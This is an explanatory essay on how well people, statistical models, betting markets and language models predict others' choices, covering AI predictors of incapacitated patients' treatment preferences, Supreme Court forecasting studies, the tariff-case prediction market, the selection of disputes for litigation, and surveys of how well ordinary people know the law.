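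In the hardest version, Alice has spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support in cases like hers, and she has often said she agrees. She recently told a friend that she is having doubts, but she still tells her family she agrees with the church because she fears their judgment. Marchegiani expects the model to repeat what Alice said most often. Her family would probably make the same mistake, because even people who know someone well may know only what that person was willing to tell them.

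Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then decide. She accepts that this could expose private matters, such as an affair, more directly than a prediction would. It would also leave the family with more to interpret.

Her argument works best against a model that gives only a prediction. Earp and colleagues reply to earlier critics that a language model can also give reasons, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. People could then check the email and weigh it against everything else they know. Such a predictor would do much of what Marchegiani's search tool does, although the reason a model gives may not be what produced its prediction.

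Some of her other objections concern fine-tuning, which strips out when a statement was made and to whom. A search tool could instead find the relevant messages and pass them to a language model with their dates. Marchegiani mentions a study outside medicine in which AI agents given interview transcripts in this way were right 84 percent of the time. She doubts the method would work with years of messages, because they wouldn't fit into the model's input, but a search tool like hers would reduce them to a manageable number.

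Reading the evidence directly may also be less useful than she assumes. A patient might leave dozens of relevant remarks about risk, pain, religion and her children, and the family would still have to decide how much each one matters. In Ditto and colleagues' trial, clear written evidence did not improve relatives' predictions. A model might weigh the remarks better than relatives can, but only a test with real patients could show that.

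Without personal evidence, a prediction from population data can still be as accurate as a relative's. Marchegiani worries that nobody can tell whether a prediction is based on personal evidence or population data. A predictor could reduce this problem by showing the population figure beside the personalized one. If 65 percent of similar people want resuscitation and the model gives Alice a 66 percent chance, the family can see that her own messages made almost no difference to the prediction.

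Other critics ask how accurate a predictor would have to be to justify its cost. Earp and colleagues report that some say it should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgment, and others would rather spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor no more accurate than relatives would still help patients who have none, and might make the decision less of a burden for family members. They add that small improvements matter when so many patients are affected, and that companies will develop most of the underlying technology anyway.

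Nobody can check these predictions against what an incapacitated patient wants. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict these patients' preferences from older data, compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask again if they recover. The illness may have changed even those who recover, but this would be a better test than asking healthy people about hypothetical comas.

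### Patients with no settled preference

Accuracy matters only if there is a right answer to predict. Some patients have never formed a view about long-term life support, and on some questions patients without a view may be a large minority. A family that chooses for such a patient isn't getting her wishes wrong. A predictor would still produce an answer, based on what she might have said if a researcher had asked.

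Many patients also care more about who decides than about what is decided. In studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, a majority would leave decisions about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Overruling a daughter because a computer is more accurate would go against what those patients asked for. Shalowitz and colleagues recognized this conflict in 2007 and called for research on whether patients and families care more about the decision or about who makes it.

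BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) argues that delivering the "right" treatment isn't enough to respect a patient's autonomy. According to Marchegiani, the bioethicist Marco Annoni similarly thinks that a preference counts as the patient's decision only if the patient expressed it in an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. A remark in an old email usually wouldn't qualify. But this objection also applies to relatives, because a son who correctly guesses what his mother would want hasn't given her a say in the decision either. The BMJ article still holds that predictors can help honor a patient's identity and ease the burden on families.

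Earp and colleagues would normally use a predictor alongside the family and doctors rather than replace relatives, so the family can still decide for patients who wanted that. This arrangement doesn't help patients who had a firm preference that their family gets wrong, because relatives are free to ignore the prediction.

Shalowitz and colleagues' third suggestion was to let people say, while they are well, whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or a predictor. Earp and colleagues describe a proposal by two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style, to have a predictor draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The person could then fix the model's mistakes before they did much harm. Someone with no opinion about feeding tubes could leave that question to her sister.

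## Forecasts and betting markets on court rulings

Knowing the law can help a forecaster predict a court's ruling, and so can knowing the judges. Most research on such forecasts concerns the US Supreme Court. Its nine justices choose most of their cases, usually difficult ones, and then affirm or reverse a lower court's decision.

### Legal experts against a statistical model

In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues compare a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for every case the Court was due to hear in the term that began in October 2002. The team consisted of two political scientists and two law professors.

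The researchers looked for experts much as a client might, by reading candidates' publications, checking their training and asking knowledgeable colleagues. The 83 participants were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each predicted up to three cases in their own specialty, according to the project's page at Washington University. Before oral argument in each case, the experts predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse and how each justice would vote. They could use any information they liked, but experts on the same case didn't discuss their predictions.

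The model used only six facts about a case: the federal circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. It consisted of eleven classification trees, which are sequences of questions that sort cases into groups. The researchers built the trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. One tree predicted whether the Court would reach a unanimous liberal decision, and another predicted whether it would reach a unanimous conservative one. If both or neither predicted unanimity, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote.

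In divided cases, the tree for Sandra Day O'Connor, a moderate whose vote often decided the outcome, started with whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard two challenges to the use of race in university admissions, one about a law school and one about undergraduates. The cases matched on all six facts, so the tree predicted a vote to reverse in both. She voted to reverse only in the undergraduate case. The two admissions policies differed in ways that a lawyer could weigh but that the six facts did not cover.

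The model predicted 51 of 68 outcomes correctly, or 75 percent, while the experts got 59.1 percent of their 171 predictions right. The model's score uses corrected forecasts because a programming error had spoiled those first posted online. The experts did slightly better on individual votes, with 67.9 percent right against the model's 66.7 percent. Part of the model's lead on outcomes comes from scoring each expert separately. The experts' score rises to 66 percent when the majority view in each case is used and seven ties are left out, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

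The model's 75 percent accuracy can be compared with that of always predicting "reverse". Reversals are common because the Court usually agrees to hear a case when some justices suspect that the lower court got it wrong. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) found that the Court had reversed in 63 percent of cases over the previous 35 terms. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) puts the figure for the 2024 term at 73 percent. If the rate in the 2002 term was in that range, always predicting "reverse" would have been 4 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the individual experts and 2 to 12 points less accurate than the model. The experts would then have done no better than someone who always guessed the most common outcome, which is also true of many relatives predicting a patient's choices.

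On individual votes, the experts probably did beat the strategy of always guessing "reverse", because over those 35 terms only 57 percent of votes were to reverse. They could predict votes well but outcomes poorly because a few justices in the middle decide the close cases. In a 5–4 case, a forecaster can get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner, or get only five right and name the right winner if the mistakes on the two sides cancel out. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on O'Connor. The model was much better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist, which explains much of its lead.

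### Knowing the law and knowing the justices

Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), in *The supreme court forecasting project*, call the model's success notable because it used no statutes, precedents or details of the dispute. But nine of its eleven trees each summarized one justice's past votes, so some of that success came from information about individual people. Nobody had to deal with the justices to get this information, so it isn't personal familiarity, but like familiarity it concerns particular individuals and wouldn't apply to a different nine. Researchers could measure how much it contributed by replacing the nine trees with a single tree for the average justice and seeing how far accuracy fell.

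The experts also relied on more than law. In a survey about their predictions, about two-thirds of their responses rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important, and over half rated the justices' general ideology as important. They also gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions. Large majorities dismissed three of the model's six facts (the circuit and each party's type) as unimportant. So the model and the experts were both predicting people, and the experts' additional legal knowledge didn't help them name more winners over the whole term.

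The experts did significantly better than the model on judicial power, which mostly covers technical questions of procedure. One such case asked whether a worker who sued his employer in state court could stop the employer from moving the case to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The model did particularly well on economic activity. These comparisons rest on only 8 judicial power cases and 16 economic activity cases.

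Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* summarizes a reply by the law professor Suzanna Sherry, who argued that law still plays a crucial part in the Court's decisions because the experts outpredicted the model for every justice in disputes over technical procedure. Few people have strong political feelings about which court should hear a lawsuit, so the wording of a statute is more likely to settle such disputes. This is a good reply, though the experts still have no advantage in the cases that most divide the justices.

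Gregory Caldeira, a political scientist, would have been astonished by any other result, because simple statistical formulas have outperformed human judgment in many studies. He suspected that people with less expertise would have made fewer mistakes, since they might pay more attention to information that conflicted with their views. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, matched the model's percentage, getting 12 of 16 cases right, 2 wrong and 2 partly right. She had the advantage of making her predictions after hearing the justices question the lawyers.

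The contest's timing also favored the model. The same nine justices had sat together since 1994, one of the longest periods without a change in the Court's history, so there was an unusually long record of their votes. Stiglitz reran a simplified version of the method on the 2024 term. Using only the two previous terms with the same nine justices, it got 70 percent of outcomes right. Using records going back to 2010, it got 72 percent, still just below the 73 percent for always predicting "reverse". When a judge retires, forecasters can no longer use what they know about that judge's habits, although statutes stay in force.

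### Two centuries of cases and a fantasy league

Katz and colleagues built a model that could handle changes in the Court's membership. It combined many classification trees and used far more information, including how often each justice had voted to reverse, dissented or taken the liberal side compared with the rest of the Court. It predicted each term from 1816 onward using only data from earlier terms. Across some 28,000 cases, it correctly predicted 70.2 percent of outcomes and 71.9 percent of votes.

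For most of those two centuries the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, so always predicting "reverse" would be a poor benchmark. The researchers instead compared their model with a rule that predicts whatever was most common in the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5 percent of outcomes and 66.2 percent of votes right. The model did less than three points better on outcomes and almost six points better on votes. Since John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the model has had little or no advantage over the simple rules.

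Caldeira's guess about less expert forecasters got a rough test in 2009, when Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league for predicting the justices' votes. *The Supreme Court and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Root 2011) reports that in the league's first term, 5,000 members made over 11,000 predictions on 81 cases. That is only about two each, so most members hardly played. A group of frequent players got almost 65 percent of cases right. Researchers later fed the league's predictions into a machine-learning model, and their best result was just over 80 percent accuracy. Because this was the best result they found, it may overstate the method's accuracy.

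FantasySCOTUS players have since done better. Their combined prediction was right in 83 percent of cases in the 2023 term and 76 percent in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Players can listen to the arguments, read the commentary and wait until just before the ruling to predict it. The experts in 2002 could do none of these things.

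*FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (Blackman, 2011) compared the league's crowd with Tom Goldstein, a leading commentator on the Court, on the last 14 cases of a term and scored it 11 to 9 for the crowd. But Goldstein made no prediction in two of those cases. He was right in 9 of the 12 he did predict, or 75 percent, against 79 percent for the crowd, which is no real difference with so few cases. As with the Swiss partners who ticked "I have no idea", the score depends on whether declining to predict counts as a mistake.

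The winner for the 2024 term, Kirill Muzyka, was a political science student from St Petersburg with no legal training. He says he listens to the arguments for friendly questions, because justices challenge both sides but seldom help the one they will vote against. He finds Samuel Alito, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson easy to read. Roberts, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett reveal less, so for them he relies more on past decisions and general philosophy. He describes the justices much as people describe a friend they know well, although he learned it all from recordings and written opinions.

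Muzyka found technical questions about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional disputes, because justices often come to the technical ones without firm views. The experts of 2002 did best on technical procedure. Statutory and procedural questions aren't identical, but the contrast makes sense if Muzyka mainly knows the justices while the experts also knew the law. Knowing the justices' views helps little when those views don't bear on the question.

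### Language models

Stiglitz trained an open language model, Llama 3.1, on about a thousand cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, using the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the hearing transcripts from each case. He then used it to predict rulings from the 2024 term, which it hadn't been trained on. The table compares its results with those of other methods for the same term.

| Method, 2024 term | Votes right | Outcomes right |
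|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| The 2002 method, rerun | 68% | 72% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun | 68% | 75% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |

The language model named more winners than the crowd, but the crowd predicted individual votes better. The sample was only 56 cases, of which the Court reversed 41 and affirmed 15. The rates Stiglitz reports imply that the model predicted "affirm" only nine times and was right in seven of them. Its whole advantage over always predicting "reverse" comes from those nine cases, and nine coin flips would come up heads at least seven times about 9 percent of the time. The model's kappa works out to about 0.48. The surrogates in the Michigan stroke study never scored above 0.18, though they had nothing like the written record of a court case.

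The model's probabilities are more informative than its yes-or-no answers. For votes, they differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. For outcomes, the model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.16. Giving every case a 73 percent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, so the model had some ability to distinguish the cases more likely to end in reversal.

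Stiglitz also trained a version without the hearing transcripts. Including them noticeably improved the predictions, especially for Jackson and Sotomayor, as Muzyka's experience would suggest. They hardly helped with Alito, whom Muzyka finds easy to read, so either the model missed something in Alito's questions or Muzyka overestimates how much he can learn from them.

The model made one of its mistakes by relying too much on its record of the justices. A man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency, and the question was whether the statute covered statements that were misleading but not false. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the exact words of a statute outweighed their usual distrust of defendants. A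 forecaster who had looked only at the statute's wording might have predicted this case correctly.

Language models without special training seem to make the same kind of mistake more often. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four models that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual political alignment, and little from analysis of the case. The models predicted too many splits along political lines, especially in prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

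*Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, published by Next Big Idea Club, reports that an author gave a popular AI model the written arguments from the 2024 term. The model also predicted too few unanimous rulings, at 21 percent of cases when the real figure was 42 percent. Some of those rulings may be compromises on a minor point, but the legal materials must often have supported the same result for justices with very different politics, and a forecaster who knows only their politics will miss that.

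Accuracy varies widely between tests. Stiglitz cites work by Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models, given suitable instructions, got 76 to 82 percent of the 2023 term's cases right, slightly below the crowd. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) gave three older models short summaries of cases that had divided the judges, and the models picked the winning side only 46 to 54 percent of the time. All three agreed with one another more often than with the courts. The summaries may have left out what decided the cases, and questions that split judges are hard for anybody.

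### When knowing the judge adds little

Unlike most judges, Supreme Court justices have no higher court to correct them, which leaves more room for their own views. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 ordinary civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. After each new document in a case, their model predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always predicting a settlement.

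Knowing how similar earlier cases had ended helped the model most. The researchers also gave it the experience and win rates of the judge and the law firms in comparable cases, but these added little. With only basic facts, such as the area of law and the types of party, the model was already right 58 percent of the time.

This weighs against reading the Supreme Court studies as proof that legal prediction depends mainly on knowing the judge. It isn't decisive, because the outcomes of the similar cases may already reflect the judge's influence. A win rate also describes a judge only crudely, and a local lawyer who has appeared before her for twenty years knows things that no court database contains. Still, the two sets of results are consistent if knowing the judges matters most where the law leaves them the most freedom.

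When Lera and colleagues' model gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time. But it assigned a probability that high at only about one document in twenty, and further filings didn't make the hard cases easier to predict.

### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market lets people bet on a ruling by trading contracts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the government wins a case and nothing if it loses, and it trades at 40 cents. A trader who thinks the government has a 50 percent chance of winning expects to receive 50 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until neither side wants to trade much more. If the price is then 40 cents, people read it as a 40 percent chance that the government will win.

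That reading is only an approximation. The price gives more weight to people who bet more, so one rich trader can move it a long way in a market with little money. Fees and the wait for a payout also keep people from correcting small errors. A contract on a court ruling has to end in "yes" or "no", but a court can rule partly for each side or send the case back on a procedural point, so traders are betting partly on how the contract's terms treat such outcomes.

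### The tariff case

The largest market on a legal ruling up to March 2026 concerned *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about whether a 1977 emergency powers law that lets the president "regulate" imports also lets him impose tariffs. The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi opened contracts on September 2, 2025, and traders bet more than $10 million.

| Date | What happened | Government's chance, from market prices |
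|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Trading opens | About 40–50% on Polymarket, at times in the 30s on Kalshi |
| September 19 and October 20 | The two sides file their written arguments | No significant change |
| November 5, morning | Before the hearing | About 40% |
| November 5, during the hearing | The government's lawyer answers questions | As low as 18% |
| November 5, afterwards | The hearing ends | About 25% |
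| Early 2026 | Traders wait for the ruling | Up to the mid-30s, then down again |
| February 2026 | The Court rules 6–3 against the tariffs | |

Prices barely moved when the written arguments came out, although these contain each side's full legal case. Prices then fell sharply as the justices asked questions, before the challengers' lawyer had spoken. One possible reading is that traders learned little from the law and a lot from the people who would apply it. The justices may have shown which way they were leaning through their questions, as Muzyka describes.

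The price movements have other possible explanations. The legal arguments were already familiar from the lower courts, so traders may have taken them into account before September and found nothing new in the filings. Few people read long legal documents on the day they come out, while anyone could follow the hearing live. The government's lawyer may also have lost winnable votes by arguing badly, in which case the hearing changed the outcome as well as revealing it. A justice's skeptical question is also about the law, so a trader who hears it learns about the weak point in the government's case as well as about the justice. Some of the fall was probably overreaction, since the price recovered from 18 to 25 percent the same day.

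Hearings can also mislead. In *Chatrie v. United States*, a man objected to the police using a warrant to collect the location records of phones near a crime. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining his records was a search under the Constitution, which one commentator found somewhat surprising. Before the ruling, the National Law Review had tested three commercial legal AI products on the case, and all three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against him. This counts only slightly in their favor, because always predicting "reverse" gives the same answer.

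The government's loss in the tariff case is only weak evidence that the market was well calibrated. The market price implied a 25 percent chance that the government would win. If that figure was right, the chance of a loss was 75 percent, compared with 60 percent if the right figure was 40 percent. The loss therefore favors the lower figure by only 75 to 60. A government win wouldn't have proved the market wrong either, since events with a 25 percent chance happen quite often.

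Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. If a market's 25-cent contracts actually paid out 40 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, researchers would need roughly 70 rulings with contracts at that price to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Supreme Court now decides fewer than 60 argued cases a term, and only some of them have a market with contracts trading near 25 cents.

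Researchers have checked calibration on this scale for prediction markets in general. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and examines how the meaning of a price varies with the subject, the time left and the amount traded. Another study of Kalshi, reported in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy*, found the market more accurate on elections and economic figures than on sports or the words Trump would use in a speech. Nobody seems to have published a similar check for court rulings, so there is not yet good reason to assume that a 25 percent price means the same thing for a legal case as for an election.

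## How well people know what the law requires in ordinary cases

Research on the Supreme Court measures how well people predict the law in the least predictable cases. Most questions about what the law requires are much easier. For example, a driver doesn't need to know how any judge thinks to find out whether she may park in front of a fire hydrant.

### Why the disputes that reach court are unusual

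Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out their model step by step, starting with two people deciding whether to settle.

Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for $100,000. A trial would cost each side $20,000, and a settlement would cost each side $5,000 to negotiate. Both think the cyclist has an 80 percent chance of winning. She expects to gain 80,000 − 20,000 = $60,000 from a trial, so she will accept any settlement of at least $65,000. The driver expects to lose 80,000 + 20,000 = $100,000, so he will pay up to $95,000. They settle, because any sum in between leaves both better off than a trial would.

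If the driver instead thinks the cyclist has only a 40 percent chance, he will pay at most $55,000. She refuses, and they go to trial. In general, a dispute goes to trial if

P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is what a trial would cost both sides together, S is what a settlement would cost them, and J is the amount at stake. Here the right-hand side is (40,000 − 10,000) / 100,000 = 0.30. The two go to trial only if the cyclist rates her chances more than 30 percentage points higher than the driver does.

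A disagreement that large is likely only in a close case. In the model, each dispute falls on a line according to how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff always wins beyond a certain cutoff. Both sides know where the cutoff is, but they can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors follow a bell curve. If the plaintiff's estimate falls on the cutoff and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, she puts her chance of winning at 50 percent and he puts it at 16 percent. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial in the cyclist's case.

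If both estimates move two standard deviations further from the cutoff, they are still the same distance apart, but the plaintiff now gives herself about a 2 percent chance of winning and the defendant gives her 0.1 percent. They settle because they now disagree so little about her chances.

The disputes that reach judgment therefore cluster near the cutoff, where the result is hardest to predict. They cluster more tightly when the two sides are better at judging their own case. If both sides' estimates were almost perfect, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials wherever the law set the cutoff.

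### How selection changes the score

This can badly distort a measure of how well people know the law. In an invented example, people judge whether 10,000 acts are legal. They correctly judge 99 percent of the 9,800 clear acts and 65 percent of the 200 unclear ones.

- Clear acts: 9,800 × 0.99 = 9,702 correct
- Unclear acts: 200 × 0.65 = 130 correct
- All acts: 9,832 of 10,000 correct, or 98.3 percent

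A researcher who studied only the disputed acts would report 65 percent accuracy. She would report the same figure even if people were right about only 90 percent of the clear acts, which would make their overall accuracy 89.5 percent. We therefore can't use court forecasts to determine how often people are right about the clear acts.

The same reasoning applies to surrogates. If a wife is right about 99 percent of 9,800 ordinary matters, such as whether her husband would mind her opening his mail, and 65 percent of 200 hard questions, such as whether he would want antibiotics in a vegetative state, she is right 98.3 percent of the time overall. Researchers studying treatment decisions would ask her only the hard questions and report 65 percent, close to the 68 percent that Shalowitz and colleagues found. They select hard questions by writing scenarios about life support, much as parties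 to lawsuits leave the hard cases for the courts by settling the easy ones.

The relatives' 68 percent and the legal experts' 59 percent on the Supreme Court both depend heavily on the selection of questions, so comparing them gives very weak evidence about whether people or laws are easier to know. Selection doesn't explain every low score, though. The German couples misjudged each other's liking for honey and licorice, which are ordinary foods.

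### Objections to the model

Priest and Klein supported their predictions mostly with graphs. Lee and Klerman formally proved several of those predictions only in 2016, including the prediction that plaintiffs' success rate approaches 50 percent as the parties' estimates become perfect.

Many economists now prefer models in which one side knows more than the other. A surgeon may know whether she made a mistake, while her patient can only guess. If the patient demands a fixed sum to settle, surgeons who know they were at fault will tend to pay it, and those who know they weren't will tend to go to trial. The surgeon is therefore likely to win the cases that are tried, and an outsider finds them hard to predict only because he lacks her information. So when forecasters do poorly on court cases, the reason may be missing facts rather than unclear law.

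Priest and Klein also overestimated how many cases settle. They knew that about 1 percent of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99 percent settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at about two-thirds in the United States and often at 20 percent or less elsewhere. With so many disputes left unsettled, the parties' estimates can't be nearly perfect. Most studies also find that plaintiffs do not win half of all trials, though Priest and Klein predicted a 50 percent rate only for disputes in which both sides have the same amount at stake. A doctor who could lose her reputation as well as the money has more at stake than the patient suing her.

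The basic claim that tried cases are unusual has held up better. In what Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, Studdert and Mello had experts review malpractice claim files, including those of settled claims. Ten percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Siegelman and Waldfogel found that the original model fit four of the six types of case they examined.

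In *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found some contrary evidence in New York records that included settlement amounts, which are usually secret. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, as it would be if chance decided which cases settled. But they found that versions of the standard models could produce the same figures.

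The comparison with surrogates requires only that court cases be a skewed sample, and nearly all the evidence supports that. The 99 percent in the example is invented, so it is not evidence that people get the remaining cases right.

### Asking people what the law is

Surveys can test that figure more directly, and people score much lower on them. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, chose four American states, each with an unusual criminal law. They asked 203 state university employees there whether their state would punish the person in each of four stories. In one story, a man learns that an old school friend has stolen all the town's police cars, and he doesn't report him. Of the four states, only South Dakota made that a crime.

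| What the person in the story did | Where it was a crime | Expected punishment, where it was a crime | Expected punishment, where it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left an injured woman without calling for help | Wisconsin | 36% | 39% |
| Killed an attacker when he could safely have driven away | North Dakota, Wisconsin | 79% | 71% |
| Did not report a friend's felony | South Dakota | 80% | 76% |
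| Shot dead a burglar who was running off with a computer monitor | All but Texas | 77% | 49% |

If everyone had known their state's law, the third column would be 100 percent in every row and the fourth would be 0. The two columns differ clearly only for the burglar. On reporting felonies, 80 percent of South Dakotans were right, but 76 percent of people in the other states gave the same answer and were wrong. People can score well without knowing anything about the particular case, as relatives can when they predict what most patients want. Over all four stories, the published percentages imply that people were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

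The respondents had lived in their state for 28 years on average, and those who had lived there longer didn't estimate its penalties any differently. Even the Texans may not have known their law. They personally favored more lenient treatment of the man who shot the burglar, and once the researchers allowed for people's attitudes toward defending property, the difference between Texas and the other states disappeared.

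The test was hard because Darley and colleagues deliberately chose laws on which states differ. They left out laws such as the one against murder, because people cannot imagine a criminal code without it. Only 29 percent of the 700 people they contacted took part. The researchers also searched newspapers in the state capitals and found no reports of anyone standing trial for breaking the laws that impose an extra duty, such as Wisconsin's duty to help. A Wisconsin resident who thinks she won't be punished for walking past an injured stranger may therefore be right, even though the statute requires her to help.

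Employment law comes up more often in most people's lives. In every American state except Montana, an employer can usually dismiss a worker hired for an indefinite term for any reason or none. Lawyers call this employment at will. The main exceptions are contracts that promise job security and reasons the law specifically forbids, such as race.

In *Norms, learning, and law*, Kim (1999) extended her Missouri survey to California and New York. In Missouri, 337 people applying for unemployment benefits had judged whether eight dismissals were lawful. They were right 51 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, but most of their errors went the same way. They called lawful dismissals unlawful 61 percent of the time, and unlawful dismissals lawful only 10 percent of the time. Most of them seem to have applied, quite consistently, a rule that employers need a good reason to fire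 someone, but the law doesn't require one.

*How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (Estlund, 2002) reports Kim's figures for all three states. About 90 percent of people thought it was unlawful to fire someone out of personal dislike, and more than 80 percent thought it was unlawful to do so in order to hire a cheaper replacement. Between 63 and 70 percent still thought firing someone to hire a cheaper replacement was illegal when the company's personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss people "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause."

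Like the relatives who read a patient's advance directive, these people had the relevant text in front of them, and few changed their minds. Estlund suggests they are partly excused because the manual overstates the employer's rights. No employer may legally fire people for their race, so readers may dismiss the whole clause as bluster.

Experience didn't correct the mistake either. Kim found that people who had been fired, had hired and fired others, or had worked longer were not significantly more accurate. Answers were also similar in the three states, although their exceptions to employment at will differ considerably.

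People did better in a broader survey. Rowell, in *Law, Belief and Aspiration*, asked 869 Americans in six states about ten of their own state's laws. According to Brian Tamanaha's 2017 review in Jotwell, they answered correctly about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy ranged from 47 percent on whether people must report felonies to 83 percent on state taxes. Almost two-thirds of Texans and Montanans wrongly believed that their state banned texting while driving. Older and better educated people tended to know more, but people were no more accurate about the laws they considered important than about the others.

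Sixty-two percent of Rowell's respondents answered correctly about employment at will, far more than Kim's results would suggest. The wording may explain the difference, since Rowell asked whether employers may fire employees at will, while Kim described particular dismissals. People might recognize the general rule and still misapply it to a worker fired because her boss dislikes her.

*Do People Know the Law?* (van Rooij, 2021) reviewed research on people's knowledge of the law in employment, family life, criminal justice, education and health care. Ignorance and misunderstanding were common in all these areas, among professionals as well as the public, although some groups knew some laws better than others.

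### Assuming that the law is fair

People who don't know a law seem to guess what it says largely from their own moral views. Darley and colleagues first asked people what punishment they would choose in each of four stories, and then what punishment they thought their state would impose. In all four, people who favored a harsher sentence expected the state to impose one. The state's actual law predicted their expectations only in the burglar story.

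Kim's explanation is similar. Workers see that employers usually give reasons for dismissals and that nearly everyone thinks they should, and conclude "that the law prohibits what fairness forbids." Estlund adds that employers encourage this belief by giving dismissed workers hearings and appeals, which they do partly because they greatly overestimate the risk of a lawsuit. On four of Rowell's ten topics, what people wanted the law to be predicted their beliefs about it better than the actual law did.

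The influence could also run the other way, if people come to approve of the laws they live under. Rowell's survey can't rule this out, but the results from the four states are evidence against it. Residents of Wisconsin, for example, favored no harsher punishment for failing to help than people elsewhere did.

People project their own views onto the law here, as they do onto a spouse, and this works well wherever the law matches their moral views. Most people probably avoid theft and assault this way, but surveys don't capture it because researchers seldom ask whether theft is legal. Surveys of legal knowledge therefore have their own selection problem. They show that people do badly where the law is surprising, but not how accurate people are across all ordinary acts.

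Rohin Shah's comparison is harder to interpret if people predict both their friends and the law from their own views. Whichever is closer to those views will be easier to predict, even if they have learned little about either. Friends and the law differ more in how people find out they were wrong. A friend who minds something can say so the same evening, while someone who breaks an obscure law usually hears nothing and may go on breaking it for years.

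However, the surveys tested only what people already believed, not what they could find by looking up the law. A lawyer, or a careful person with an hour for research, should do much better on questions such as whether a state imposes a duty to retreat.

### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Knowing the law doesn't make lawyers good judges of their own chances in court. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 lawyers across the United States to name the minimum they aimed to achieve in a case set for trial and estimate their chances of achieving it. Lawyers who put their chances between 86 and 100 percent succeeded 70 percent of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Charles Sturt University's *Lawyer confidence is no reliable predictor of case outcome* reports that lawyers with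 more years in practice were no better calibrated.

When researchers asked 84 criminal defense lawyers whether lawyers would be overconfident about winning, just under half said yes.

Case selection probably makes lawyers look worse at predicting outcomes than they are. The cyclist and the driver went to trial because her side put her chances at 80 percent and his side put them at 40. If her true chance was 60 percent, both sides were overconfident by 20 points. If their lawyers had been more realistic, the two would have settled, and the case would probably never have been set for trial. A sample of lawyers preparing for trial will therefore contain too many optimists.

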